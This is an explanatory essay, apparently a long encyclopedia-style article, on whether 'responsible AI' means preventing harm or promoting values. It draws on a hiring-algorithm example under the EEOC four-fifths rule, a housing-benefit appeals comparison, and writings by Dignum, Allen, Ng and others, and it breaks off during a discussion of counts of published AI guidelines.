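# What "responsible AI" means: promoting values or preventing harm

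## What "responsible AI" means and where the term came from

Responsible AI is a label for building, using and governing artificial intelligence in an acceptable way. Companies, governments, armies and university researchers say they practise it but disagree about what it requires. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the idea written for the British research programme BRAID, found no agreed criteria for the term, even among people who use it sincerely.

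Much of the disagreement is between two readings of the term. On the harm-led reading, responsible AI means finding out what harm an AI system may cause, measuring it and reducing it. On the values-led reading, it means shaping the technology and the institutions around it from the start so that they advance chosen values such as liberty, fairness and democracy. Many people combine the two, but which one a project starts from makes a practical difference, as a small hiring example shows.

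### One hiring tool, two readings

Suppose a company uses software to read CVs and pick which applicants to interview. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the software picks 30 men and 20 women.

An analyst who takes the harm-led view starts by comparing selection rates. The hiring tool selects men at a rate of 0.30 and women at a rate of 0.20, so the women's rate is about 67% of the men's. American regulators assess such differences using the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978. Under the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool is below that threshold, and with 30 men selected, it would have to select 24 women to meet it.

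The next step is to correct the tool. In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring algorithms, the EEOC told employers who find an adverse impact during development that they can adjust the tool or choose another. It added that building an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer who considered a less discriminatory version may be liable for rejecting it.

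The ratio is only a first check, and the EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". It can mislead when the numbers are small. If the software were equally likely to pick men and women, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 30 against 20 about one time in ten, so the gap isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. With 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the ratio is the same, but chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. The rule can also pass a tool despite a difference that is unlikely to be chance. A tool that picks 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,700 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.9, but chance would very rarely produce a difference that large.

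A bad ratio doesn't settle the legal question either. An employer may keep a tool with an adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless a comparably effective and less discriminatory alternative is available. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the guidance on algorithms, reduces the legal question for any screening device to whether it measures what the job requires.

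The benchmark may not last much longer. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review. The underlying statute stays in force, so a rejected applicant could still sue over a tool's unequal effects, but employers would lose the agency's standard method for defending such a tool.

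Someone who takes the values-led view instead starts by asking whether software should rank applicants at all, who decided that it should, and whether anybody asked the people it would rank. They also ask how a rejected applicant can find out the reason and contest it. In *Responsible AI by Design, Not for Compliance*, a 2025 white paper from the non-profit AnitaB.org, Swan and Aguilar describe a similar tool that overvalues graduates of elite universities because the company's past successful hires attended them. They want social scientists, ethicists and affected people involved early, since developers on their own may not notice the bias before launch.

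That tool could pass the four-fifths test, which compares applicants by race, sex and ethnic group but not by university. If the software rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason that affects men and women of every race equally, the applicant has no complaint to bring to the EEOC. Burrows warns of such rejections, which even the employer cannot explain. But the values-led questions can miss problems too. A committee could spend months on the purpose of ranking people and never notice the gap between the 30 and the 20 if nobody counted.

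### Harm, risk, value, right and mitigation

A harm is a setback to the interests or rights of a person or group, relative to some baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether something counts as a harm. Suppose that before the company bought the software, its recruiters read the CVs themselves and picked 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women. The software has helped women relative to the recruiters' choices, but it harms them relative to equal selection rates. A vendor will tend to prefer the first comparison and a rejected applicant the second, and more measurement can't settle which one to use.

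A risk is a possible harm, weighed by how likely and how severe it is. A common shortcut is to multiply the harm's probability, *p*, by its severity, *s*, to get a risk of *p* × *s*. But this can give different risks the same score. For example, the certain rejection of one qualified applicant scores the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of rejecting a hundred of them, although the second could exclude a whole group at once.

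A value is something people think is worth protecting or advancing, such as privacy, equality or self-government. Naming a value doesn't settle what it requires. Equality in hiring, for example, might mean selecting men and women at equal rates, or giving equally qualified people equal chances. These two standards conflict when qualifications differ between male and female applicants.

A fundamental right is a legally protected claim, such as the claim to non-discrimination or a fair hearing, that ordinary gains in welfare do not override. If the hiring software saves recruiters 400 hours a year, a risk assessment can count those hours as a benefit, but they do not justify rejecting a woman because she is a woman. The law sets some limits on these claims, such as the business-necessity defence, but a company cannot add its own by citing efficiency.

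Mitigation means making a harm less likely or less severe without giving up the system. Retraining the hiring software makes wrong rejections less likely. Having a person reread the rejected CVs makes them less severe, because some applicants get back into consideration. Scrapping the software is not a mitigation, so reviewers who can only recommend mitigations cannot reject it.

### From responsible innovation to a company label

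The worry behind the term predates the AI industry. In the 1970s and 1980s the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that responsibility has to grow with human power and extend to future generations and the natural world. In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody can foresee its effects well at that stage. By the time the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily.

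Responsible innovation, a research-policy movement of the 2010s, took inspiration from both. The phrase came out of preparations for a Dutch research programme between 2005 and 2007, and the European Union later made the idea a main focus of Horizon 2020, its science-funding programme. René von Schomberg, one of the movement's leading writers, thought existing risk assessment was insufficient. He wanted to govern the process of innovation so that its products would be socially desirable. As Tollon and Vallor recount, that meant assessing new technologies "beyond their anticipated market benefits and risks".

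In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave the movement its best-known framework. They defined responsible innovation as looking after the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present", with four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through an innovation's possible effects, including unintended ones. Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions examine their own assumptions and purposes. Inclusion means bringing the public and affected groups into the discussion early. Responsiveness means being able to change direction in response to what the other three reveal. For the hiring tool, responsiveness is probably the hardest, because somebody in the company must have the authority to stop the project after hearing from applicants. The framework covers harm under anticipation, but it also includes questions about purpose that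 a risk assessment does not usually raise.

The movement did not settle how far responsibility depends on a product's properties, and that question carried over into AI. Von Schomberg tied responsibility mainly to those properties and less to the product's owners and creators. Tollon and Vallor think this plays down the setting in which people use the product. For example, a recruiter might use the same CV software to find good applicants whom colleagues had overlooked, or to reject nine-tenths of applicants without reading their CVs.

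The term "responsible AI" appeared in 2017. According to Tollon and Vallor, it began as a reassuring name for research at AI companies and large consulting firms, which wanted their products to meet public expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture have all since written internal principles under that name or a similar one. National governments followed with their own strategies.

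An academic literature on AI ethics already existed, but Tollon and Vallor suggest that businesses were more comfortable with the word "responsible". Calling work responsible expresses approval without requiring the speaker to say what justifies it. "Ethics" raises unsettled questions about justice or the good life, and it implies a need for people trained to discuss them. An engineering department can take "responsible" to mean following the right process with the right tools, such as checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks. Tollon and Vallor offer this as a possible explanation, inferred from how companies used the word, and it seems plausible. It also explains why the corporate version leaned towards the harm-led reading, since checklists and benchmarks suit a finite list of known problems.

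The word "responsible" can be abused because it implies approval before anyone has examined what an organisation does. Critics use the term "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for when an organisation uses the language of ethics to appear responsible without changing its conduct. Tollon and Vallor cite a 2021 study by Paul de Laat, which found that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had introduced concrete steps to carry them out.

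Academic writers meanwhile gave the term a more demanding meaning. In 2019 the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, published the book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. It defines responsible AI as people's responsibility to develop intelligent systems in line with basic human values, so that people can flourish and live well in a sustainable world. Yorke-Smith (2020), in a review, quotes Dignum as saying that the term concerns "our own role" and not the characteristics of the systems. This reading is almost purely values-led, and it reverses von Schomberg's emphasis by placing the duty on people, whatever the properties of the product.

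Dignum's 2019 definition is hard to violate. A vendor of CV software could endorse it without changing any code. Yorke-Smith asks of the book's central point, "Who would disagree with this?", and regrets that Dignum included no case studies to illustrate the principles.

Dignum's later formulations are stricter. Dignum (2022), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a conference keynote that shares the book's main title, introduced "the question zero" and held people and organisations accountable for their decision to use AI in a given setting, as well as for what the system then does. In *AI*, a set of lecture slides from 2025, Dignum phrased the question as "Should this AI system be built at all?" A definition that includes this question can rule out some systems, so the company with the CV software might have to conclude that it should hire two more recruiters instead.

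### Four senses of the term

Companies, governments and academics all use the term "responsible AI", but they often misunderstand each other because they use it for different kinds of things. Tollon and Vallor distinguish four senses. Responsible AI can be an interdisciplinary research agenda to develop and apply the knowledge and skills needed to make AI socially and ethically acceptable. It can be a governance ambition, as when a company or a state announces principles and promises to follow them. It can be a desired type of product, with fairness or safety among its features. It can also be the community of people with a stake in these efforts, from engineers and regulators to artists and campaigners.

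Each sense calls for different evidence. If the maker of the hiring tool says that its product is responsible, a buyer can ask for selection rates and an explanation of the scores. If the maker says that it has committed itself to responsible AI, selection rates are irrelevant, and the buyer should ask what the company has ever decided not to do because of that commitment. Problems arise when a company uses evidence for one sense to support a claim about another, such as when it answers a question about its software by pointing to the ethics researchers it funds.

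There can also be a gap between a product and the people behind it. Tollon and Vallor contrast OpenAI's charter, which promises that AI will benefit everyone, with what they describe as the company's exploitation of labourers in Kenya. They remark that the "AI" could perhaps count as responsible even though the people who build and deploy it do not. Testing the software's outputs would not reveal irresponsible conduct by those people.

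Some prefer to speak of an "ecosystem" because no single group owns the term "responsible AI". The metaphor reflects the term's varied use, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to release a particular tool.

### AI ethics, trustworthy AI and AI safety

Three other terms partly overlap with responsible AI. AI ethics is the study of the moral questions that AI raises, including foundational questions that may never affect any product, such as what it means to be human. The European Union and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology usually use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI with a listed set of desirable properties. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing accidents, enabling misuse or escaping human control.

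People who work under these labels do not always keep them distinct. Dignum's book separates ethics from responsibility because ethics can stop at observing, whereas responsible AI "demands action", yet Dignum's 2022 keynote uses responsible, ethical and trustworthy AI as alternative names for the same thing. Tollon and Vallor count AI safety as part of responsible AI, since both aim to reduce AI's harms and secure its benefits. They also report deep divides between researchers who focus on future catastrophe and those who focus on bias, fraud and disinformation today. Both groups spend much of their time on harm and disagree mostly about which harms to put first, so their dispute is different from the one between promoting values and preventing harm.

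### Three questions that separate the readings

The disagreement over whether responsible AI means promoting values or preventing harm can be divided into three questions. The first is whether the aim is to promote something good or prevent something bad. The second is whether the work addresses one system or the institutions around it. The third is whether the work begins before or after the decision to build or buy a system.

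Preventing harm and promoting values overlap, because preventing discrimination is one way of advancing equality, but they differ in when the work is finished. An analyst whose job is to meet the four-fifths threshold is done once the hiring tool selects 24 women for every 30 men. A colleague who wants to widen opportunity has no reason to stop there, and might also use the software to look for people who would never have thought of applying.

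Even the American anti-discrimination rules can be applied to a whole hiring process rather than a single tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, the software passes 30 of the men and 20 of the women to interview, and the interviewers hire 10 of the men and 9 of the women. The overall hiring rates are 10% and 9%, a ratio of 0.9. Under what the EEOC calls the "bottom line" approach, federal agencies would not usually expect the employer to examine the software separately, though this describes how the agencies use their discretion, not what a court would decide. The aim is still to prevent harm, but what is being assessed is now the employer's hiring process. One can also look beyond that process and ask who may buy such software or who hears the appeals.

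Someone who looks only at the system can miss a harm much worse than a skewed ratio. Tollon and Vallor cite *A Mulching Proposal*, a 2019 satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin about an imaginary company that turns old people into food. The writers improve the fairness, accountability and transparency of the company's algorithm until it does well on all three, but the company still kills people.

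Timing is the least reliable way to distinguish the two readings. Values are supposed to come early and harm reduction late, but harm analysis can also come early. The EEOC suggested that employers ask a vendor about unequal selection rates while still deciding whether to rely on its tool. Dignum describes question zero as "preventive" and lists potential harms alongside societal benefits among the things to consider before anyone builds. Values can also come late. Swan and Aguilar define responsible AI as "values-driven" and want it to begin at the inception of an idea, but they argue at length against treating it as a checklist for a finished tool, which suggests that some people do treat it that way.

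The answers vary independently, as some ways of working on the same hiring tool show:

| Work on the hiring tool | Aim | Object | Begins before the decision to build or buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst compares selection rates every quarter and retrains the software | Prevent a bad | One system | No |
| A buyer asks the vendor for selection rates before signing | Prevent a bad | One system | Yes |
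| A regulator checks the whole route from application to job offer | Prevent a bad | Institutions | No |
| Employees and applicants debate whether software should rank anyone | Advance a good | Institutions | Yes |
| A company reviews its finished software against its published values | Advance a good | One system | No |

In practice, the two approaches tend to focus on different stages. Harm reduction usually deals with existing systems, because measuring selection rates requires running the tool, at least in a trial. Debates about purpose tend to happen early, because they have much less influence once the company has signed the contract and let two recruiters go.

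## The arguments for promoting values and for preventing harm

The fullest recent case for the values-led reading comes from a group around the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap for governing AI*, object to governance that only reacts to harm, punishes it and defends the status quo. They want governments to decide what technology is for and steer towards that. Their argument, which builds on four propositions in Allen and colleagues' 2024 preprint, runs roughly as follows:

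1. Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
2. People flourish only if they have autonomy. This takes negative liberties, which protect their person, property, conscience, speech and associations, and positive liberties, which let them run their own lives and share in public decisions.
3. Autonomy therefore depends on democratic institutions, and on an economy that gives people some power as well as an income.
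4. Existing ways of protecting people from AI mostly protect negative liberties.
5. So governing AI well takes more than preventing harm. It also takes investment in public goods, skilled people and democracy itself.

The first premise is very demanding. A card game isn't irresponsible just because it does nothing for human flourishing. Allen and colleagues partly concede this by accepting that consumer demand may justify a technology with minimal risks, though not one with high risks. But then someone has to assess the risks before knowing whether the duty to advance flourishing applies.

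The fourth premise has some support. Fourie (2025), in *Beyond Risk*, cites a finding that nearly 80% of empirical studies of responsible AI applications concerned high-risk settings. That suggests a preoccupation with risk, but a risk analyst need not ignore positive liberties. Allen and colleagues give the example of software that advises judges on bail. If its training data reflect racial bias, its recommendations may reinforce that bias. If judges hand over more and more of their decisions to it, the public may also lose confidence in the courts. Allen and colleagues call both outcomes risks, and an analyst with a broad enough idea of harm could record them.

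But a list of harms can't justify the rest of their programme. They give governments six tasks. Someone who takes the harm-led view could accept the tasks of mitigating harm, blocking bad actors and keeping human control over new capabilities. But finding that a system had hurt someone wouldn't be enough to justify the other three, which are to steer research towards public goods, build up people's skills and strengthen democratic institutions.

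*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about how AI models behave. Its authors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that developers have concentrated on preventing bad behaviour, and that a model can satisfy a growing checklist of prohibitions and still flatter or distract its users. Developers then have to fix failures one at a time, sometimes after the damage is done. A model that aims to help people flourish might avoid many of these failures without a separate rule for each. The evidence is an analogy with psychology, where methods for increasing well-being have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The paper presents the idea as a possibility, and results from human patients are weak evidence about language models.

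### Two systems with equal expected harm

Another argument for the values-led reading is that a risk assessment can miss a loss of power. It adds up what happens to people, and that total can stay the same even when people lose the power to object to a decision.

Suppose a city handles 10,000 applications for housing benefit a year and is choosing between two AI systems. A wrongful refusal costs a family €3,000. System A wrongly refuses 200 families a year, but they can appeal to a human officer. Half appeal successfully, which reduces their loss to €600, the cost of the delay. System B is more accurate and wrongly refuses only 120 families, but its decisions are final.

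| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 120 |
| Reversed on appeal | 100 | 0 |
| Total loss | 100 × €3,000 + 100 × €600 = €360,000 | 120 × €3,000 = €360,000 |
| Expected loss per applicant | €36 | €36 |

If only expected harm matters, the city has no reason to prefer either system, and it should choose B if B's makers eliminate one more error. But under B, all 10,000 applicants, including those who get the right decision, depend on a system they can't challenge.

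*The urban right to AI*, a 2026 paper on AI in public space, describes rights as creating "standing", which is what B's applicants lose. It separates privilege rights, which give people access and protection, from power rights, which let them contest a system, revise it or shut it down. B's applicants have a fair amount of protection but no power rights. In a related point about private companies, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) locates the greatest risk to human rights where people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed. Under those conditions, people's rights can suffer even when the AI's outputs are accurate.

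The argument's three premises are that a right of appeal gives people a power even if they never use it, that expected harm measures only outcomes, and that it matters whether people have power over decisions about their own lives. If all three are true, expected harm can't be the whole test of a responsible system.

Someone who takes the harm-led view can answer that losing the right to appeal is itself a harm, and add it to the total. If the right is worth €5 to each applicant, B's total rises by €50,000 to €410,000, and the city should choose A. But it is hard to see where the figure of €5 would come from, and any figure treats the right as something the city may trade for accuracy. At €5 each, B would have the lower total again if its makers reduced wrongful refusals from 120 to 103.

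Appeals also matter for managing risk, because the 100 reversals a year show the city where system A goes wrong. If a software update doubled B's errors, the city might go on believing the figure of 120 for years.

### Why start from harm

People who disagree about what makes a life good can often agree that a particular outcome is bad. A conservative and a socialist may want different things from housing benefit, but neither wants the city to refuse an eligible family by mistake. If binding rules should rest on what citizens have in common, this agreement is a reason to focus them on preventing harm. Even Laukkonen and colleagues grant that avoiding harm is easier than promoting flourishing and can be justified whatever values are at stake.

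But people agree about values too, at least in general terms. Nelson's *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, reports the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens. Over 90% supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion and gender equality, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson thinks AI policy should build on these "public values".

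Agreement of this kind tends to break down when people apply it. As Nelson says, everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but people disagree vehemently about affirmative action. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, finds broad consensus that AI should contribute to the common good but no clarity about what that means. People also disagree about harms. Almost everyone opposes discrimination, but Americans disagree about whether a hiring tool discriminates if it unintentionally selects men and women at unequal rates. That disagreement lies behind the EEOC's plan to withdraw its four-fifths guidelines. So harms are easier to agree on than values in clear cases, such as the mistaken refusal, but probably not in contested ones.

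A better argument for starting from harm is that regulators can enforce rules against it. To penalise an organisation, a regulator has to show that it broke a rule. An inspector can count wrongful refusals, but would struggle to prove that a city had failed to advance human flourishing. Supporters also argue that sorting systems by risk lets governments concentrate on the most serious dangers and leave harmless products alone, as Fry (2025) describes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski writes in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that harms from AI are often systemic, hard to trace to a cause or still in the future. Such harms are difficult to deal with through lawsuits, so rules that reduce risk in advance seem a good fit.

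Kaminski (2023) nevertheless criticizes risk regulation in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, arguing that it has trouble with harms that people dispute or can't quantify, and that it gives the public few ways to take part. Fry argues that the way governments construct and calculate risks reproduces existing inequalities. This could happen in the housing example, where the €3,000 loss is an average and the same refusal could inconvenience one family but lead to eviction for another.

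Flourishing can be measured, and researchers already run large surveys of it in several countries, covering health, life satisfaction, sense of purpose and close relationships. The results would be poor evidence against a particular company, because nobody could tell how much of a change in national life satisfaction was due to one product. Harm is therefore a better basis for penalties than flourishing, but a government could still use the surveys to decide what to fund.

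The most serious objection to promoting values is that somebody powerful has to choose them. Allen and colleagues describe the Chinese government's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require services to reflect "socialist core values". This is a values-led rule, since the state decides what the technology should serve and steers companies towards it. Companies can impose values less openly. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a model designed to encourage flourishing may contain hidden assumptions about the good life and push users towards them. They want users and communities to choose a model's goals for themselves. That would help, although a company that offers a choice of values still decides which ones to include.

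Allen and colleagues have a stronger reply. The liberties they want to protect include voting, running for office and helping to shape the rules one lives under, so citizens could reverse a bad choice of values. A government that promoted prosperity while restricting those liberties would fail their test.

Rules against harm can be just as much of an imposition. The Chinese measures also forbid content that subverts state power or undermines social stability, which treats threats to the state's own interests as harms to prevent. Under either reading, citizens need some way to contest what officials count as a value or a harm.

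### Baselines and rights

Defenders of the values-led reading also reply that choosing a baseline for harm is a value judgement, as in the hiring example. In the housing example, system B takes something away from applicants if the city has always heard appeals. If the benefit is new and nobody has ever been able to appeal, B leaves applicants no worse off than before, and wrongs them only if they were entitled to a hearing.

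Deciding how much harm is acceptable takes another value judgement. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out that even safety engineers, who have long experience of measuring physical danger, have no universal standard of acceptable risk. The standard varies by industry and application.

So the harm-led reading depends on some values, but that doesn't mean regulators need a complete account of human flourishing. They can use rights as limits. For example, a city can rule out final decisions without a hearing, and its citizens can support that rule for religious, liberal or purely practical reasons. *The urban right to AI* calls such a limit a "floor" and stresses its importance in public space, where residents can't easily opt out.

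Legal scholars disagree about how firm these limits are. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes a test that weighs an application's benefits against its possible harms, given the size of the risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that protecting fundamental rights is compatible with quantifying risk. It interprets the European Union's AI law as aiming for a sufficiently low risk to those rights when balanced against a system's purpose, which gives rights a lot of weight but still allows trade-offs.

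Numerical estimates can still be combined with firm limits if they are used to meet the limits rather than to decide whether to keep them. The city can estimate how often its appeals office will miss a deadline and spend money to make delays less frequent, without asking how much extra accuracy would justify closing the office.

But limits only rule systems out, and give no reason to build one permissible system instead of another. For this reason, Allen and colleagues consider privacy, accountability and transparency insufficient guides to what society should do with AI. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues for starting from forward-looking policy considerations instead of a framework of rights.

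### Values that a design promotes and values that it respects

*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) offers a way to combine goals with limits. It adapts value-sensitive design, a family of methods that identify the values of affected people and turn them into design requirements. It distinguishes between values that a design promotes, which designers should meet as far as possible, and values that it respects, which usually become constraints that any acceptable design must satisfy.

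One can write this as a problem of constrained optimisation. Let *G*(*d*) be how well a design *d* serves the promoted value, and let *R*ᵢ(*d*) be how well it does on respected value *i*. The designer's task is to

maximise *G*(*d*), subject to *R*ᵢ(*d*) ≥ *r*ᵢ for every *i*,

where *r*ᵢ is the minimum acceptable level. If the city treats accuracy as the goal and the right of appeal as a constraint, it must reject system B even if B's wrongful refusals fall to 50. There is no longer an exchange rate between the two.

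Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the method with Corona-Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020. People could use it to donate health data from their phones and smartwatches to help track Covid-19. In this example, the app should promote good health, a value taken from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and respect human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which come from a list by a European Union expert group. Designers also have to study the setting in which people will use the app. Scholars had warned, for example, that employers might require workers to use a supposedly voluntary app, and that pandemic apps might give people a false sense of security and make them less careful about keeping their distance.

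The distinction resolves part of the dispute. A project can promote one value and respect several others, so nobody has to make a general choice between doing good and avoiding harm. But promoted and respected values don't correspond neatly to the two readings. Reducing infections is the good that the app promotes, and it also prevents harm. The distinction is about how designers treat a value, and they could either promote or respect most values.

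Part of the dispute remains because designers still have to decide which values are constraints and how high to set each minimum. Corona-Datenspende used pseudonyms instead of names, but Umbrello and van de Poel note that someone might still be able to identify users. If privacy requires that identification be impossible, the institute should not have released the app, but the app may meet the minimum if identification only has to be difficult.

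A company could also accept every constraint and deny that it has a duty to promote anything. Umbrello and van de Poel want a commitment to social good as well, because a product can avoid most ethical harms and still contribute nothing to society. This is the values-led reading, which their method assumes without proving.

### Ethics washing and the Montréal Declaration

Promoting values without constraints is open to abuse. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that companies can use the Sustainable Development Goals to legitimise technology that violates basic ethical principles, and they see signs of this on the websites of some large firms. Critics of the values-led reading can turn this kind of ethics washing into a general objection, because a statement of values is easy to publish and, like Dignum's 2019 definition, can be hard to violate.

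Dignum now thinks the term "responsible AI" has itself suffered this fate. Dignum's *From Responsible AI to Custodianship of AI* (2025), a LinkedIn essay that reappeared on a blog in January 2026, describes the term as "captured and hollowed out". According to Dignum, it has become shorthand for checklists, compliance tools and branding, and consulting firms sell it as a way to build trust. Dignum proposes "custodianship" instead, meaning a continuing practice of care and accountability. It has five commitments:

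- Ask why a project needs AI at all, and consult the public about the answer.
- Hold people and institutions accountable, since AI cannot bear responsibility.
- Share benefits and burdens fairly, and include the people most affected in decisions.
- Assess risks before deployment, define when to pause or stop, and keep monitoring afterwards.
- Make ethical reflection part of everyday work and incentives.

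A consulting firm could sell custodianship too, despite the new word. The commitment to define in advance when a project will pause or stop would be the hardest to fake, because outsiders could check whether the organisation did so. It would also be the most familiar to an analyst who starts from harm.

Harm reduction has its own version of ethics washing. Fearnley and Habli cite work on "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model's capabilities as progress on safety.

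Even a sincere and detailed statement of values can take a narrow view of AI. In *Responsible AI*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, the legal scholar Jennifer Raso (2024) makes this argument about the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. Researchers, mostly from the University of Montréal, directed two years of consultations before the Declaration's release in December 2018. Its ten principles include well-being, autonomy, solidarity, democratic participation and sustainable development. Raso objects to two distinctions that recur throughout the text.

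The first is between artificial and natural intelligence. Raso argues that by contrasting machines with individual humans, the drafters overlooked how software, databases, officials and agencies work together to make government decisions. The Declaration says, for instance, that people should receive a justification stating the most important factors behind an AI system's decision. A family refused housing benefit might get an accurate account of what the software did but never learn that a clerk had entered the wrong income. A text can therefore aim at good ends and still consider only one system at a time, and these are separate questions among the three that distinguish the readings.

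The second distinction is between the future and the present or past. The drafters described harms as future possibilities, although algorithmic systems were already wrongly denying people benefits. Raso accepts that a visionary document will look ahead, but thinks this one let its drafters avoid asking whether some existing technologies should be illegal.

Raso also complains that responsible AI initiatives have no "teeth". Engineers and lawyers have broad ethical principles too, but their professions back them with licensing, complaints procedures and penalties. Although the Declaration came out of consultations, the public record doesn't show who took part or how far they could dissent, so it is difficult to tell whose values the ten principles represent.

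### Is "safety" a better word?

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng also defends the term "responsible AI", but for different reasons from Dignum's. *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, a letter he published during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, compares aeroplanes with laptops. An aeroplane can be unsafe because of how it was built, even with a skilled pilot, whereas a laptop's safety depends entirely on what people do with it. Ng thinks AI is like the laptop, a general-purpose technology whose harms come from particular applications, such as sexually explicit deepfakes of real people. On this view, "AI safety" wrongly blames the technology, while "responsible AI" places the duty on the people who build and use applications.

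The comparison with laptops works for a tool that does only what its user intends, but it is much less convincing for a system that learns things its designers never intended. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra scrutiny. The designers remove ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. The network may still learn a biased rule that nobody foresaw and that is hard to detect. A conscientious official could then use the network exactly as intended and still treat people unfairly, so by Ng's test it resembles the aeroplane.

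Ng's responsible AI is also mostly about preventing harm. Its purpose is to discourage harmful applications so that society can benefit from other applications sooner. Dignum and Ng therefore use "responsible AI" for different projects.

"Safety" has come to include much of what other people call fairness or ethics. Fearnley and Habli call this "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. They start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that people now apply the word to new kinds of harm from AI, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as damage to users' emotional well-being. A discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, covered bias, unfairness and disruption to labour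 markets.

Some critics think the word "safety" now covers too much. Fearnley and Habli quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination at work. If safety includes everything, the word gives little guidance to the people responsible for it. But Fearnley and Habli also see an advantage in the broader meaning. Engineers in some industries write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and a broader concept of safety requires them to state more clearly which harms they mean. Fearnley and Habli don't take a position on whether the change is good overall.

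Brian Chen, of the research organisation Data & Society, has the opposite worry, that making fairness part of safety will narrow it. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by declaring a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this legitimised lawful violence, and the aim of policy shifted from ending violence to modernising the police. Chen fears that "safe AI" will likewise leave campaigners with audits and reporting requirements, but no way to challenge the surveillance and workers' weak bargaining power that make AI profitable. One historical parallel can't show that this will happen, but audits do suit some complaints much better than others.

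The word "safety" is broad enough to be politically useful. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea that groups can cooperate on without agreeing what it means, and argues that the question to ask is "safety for whom?" Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a Californian bill that was mainly about mass casualties and major financial damage. A model could meet either standard of safety and fail the other.

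Tasioulas and Chen could both be right, because a government can add fairness to a safety agency's duties without giving the agency any new methods. Such an agency would probably check whether system B refuses housing benefit to some groups more often than others. It would have no reason to object to the lack of an appeal unless someone had already decided that applicants are entitled to one.

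## What studies of many definitions show

Several research teams have compared large numbers of AI guidelines, and their counts give some support to the view that responsible AI is mainly about preventing harm. The guidelines mention preventing harm more often than doing good, though the size of the gap depends on how the researchers sorted the words. But the guidelines mention fairness more often than either.

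### Harm and benefit in published guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, from companies, governments, universities and campaign groups. One researcher tagged every relevant passage with a code. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 were about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into 11 principles and counted how many documents mentioned each.

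Sixty documents mentioned non-maleficence, the ethicists' term for avoiding harm, and 41 mentioned beneficence, or doing good. Jobin and colleagues conclude that the AI community puts preventing harm ahead of promoting good. They suspect this partly reflects a general human tendency to give more weight to bad things.

The count alone doesn't support that conclusion. A document that mentions both principles counts towards both totals, whichever it puts first. Since 60 and 41 add up to 101 and there are only 84 documents, at least 17 must mention both, and as many as 41 could.

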